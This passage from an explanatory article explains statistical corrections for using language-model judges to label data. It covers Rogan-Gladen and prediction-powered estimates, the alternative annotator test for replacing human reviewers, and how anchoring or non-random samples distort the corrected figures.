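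Lee and colleagues found that the Rogan-Gladen correction can give a less precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly, without a model. If the model judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise. Just above that level, it is more precise only when the true rate is near 50%. At 90%, it is more precise for true rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

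A company can use such results to plan how many human labels it needs. To estimate the share of severe tickets to within one percentage point, it would need about 4,900 human labels without the model and about 3,400 with it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating these numbers, and warns that people who treat predictions as correct labels will collect too few human labels.

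### May the model replace a reviewer?

The methods so far correct a total. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead presents a test of whether an organization may use a model in place of a human labeler. The test needs at least three people to label the same random sample of cases, usually 50 to 100.

The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether that reviewer or the model agrees more with the others. Suppose Ana and Ben call a post harassment and Carla doesn't. When Carla is left out, a model that calls the post harassment agrees with both remaining reviewers and Carla agrees with neither, so the model does better on this post. If the two tie, both get credit.

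The organization sets an allowance for the model's lower cost, such as 10 percentage points. The model counts as beating a reviewer if a statistical test shows that it does better or falls short by less than the allowance. The model passes if it beats at least half the reviewers after the results are adjusted for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that commercial models such as GPT-4o passed on eight of them.

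This test is more informative than asking whether a kappa of 0.68 is good enough, because it compares the model with the people it would replace. But the basic test works poorly when violations are rare. If only one of 100 posts breaks the rule and all three reviewers recognize it, a model that calls every post harmless ties with them on 99 posts and loses on one, so it passes with an allowance of 10 points. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for unbalanced labels.

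Passing this test also doesn't mean that the model's totals are right, since any consistent tendency of the model affects every label. A company that then replaces its reviewers still needs to correct the figures it calculates from the model's labels.

### What the corrections assume

A correction depends on the accuracy of the human labels it uses. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and then treat their answer as the truth. For a judgment call, the corrected figure therefore estimates what the same reviewers would have said about all the cases. If the reviewers all misread the rule in the same way, the correction won't remove that error.

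The sample must also be random, or at least give every ticket some known chance of being selected. Suppose the engineers check only tickets that the model labeled severe. They find that 27% of these are not severe and lower the estimate from 12% to 8.7%. The correct estimate is about 16%, because the model also missed severe tickets, and those had no chance of being selected.

The model and its prompt must stay the same for the sample and the full collection. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions were made independently of the data used for the analysis. If engineers adjust the prompt until the model matches the 500 human labels, the correction will be close to zero even if the model mislabels many of the other 99,500 tickets.

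Anchoring does similar damage. Suppose the engineers see the model's rating first and accept it in 80% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed:

| | Blind engineers | Anchored engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe according to the engineers | 15% | 11.8% |
| Severe only to the engineers | 7% | 1.4% |
| Severe only to the model | 3% | 0.6% |
| Model's apparent sensitivity | 53% | 88% |
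| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 16.0% ± 2.8 | 12.8% ± 1.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen estimate | 17.0% | 12.9% |

Anchoring shrinks the correction from 4 points to 0.8 because the correction consists entirely of disagreements between people and the model, and anchored reviewers disagree with the model less often. It also cuts the margin of error by more than half, so the wrong estimate appears more precise than the right one. Labeling more tickets this way would narrow the margin further without fixing the estimate. Design-based supervised learning fails for the same reason. A model is also more likely to pass the alternative annotator test if the reviewers have copied its answers.

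Anchoring also hides the usual warning signs. Fiedler recommends seven steps for reporting results from model judges, including giving J with a confidence interval, stating how the human labels were used and making weaker claims when J is low. In the ticket example, J is much higher with anchored engineers than with blind ones, so a careful reader would trust the worse estimate more. Anyone who publishes a corrected figure should therefore also report what the reviewers saw before they chose their labels.
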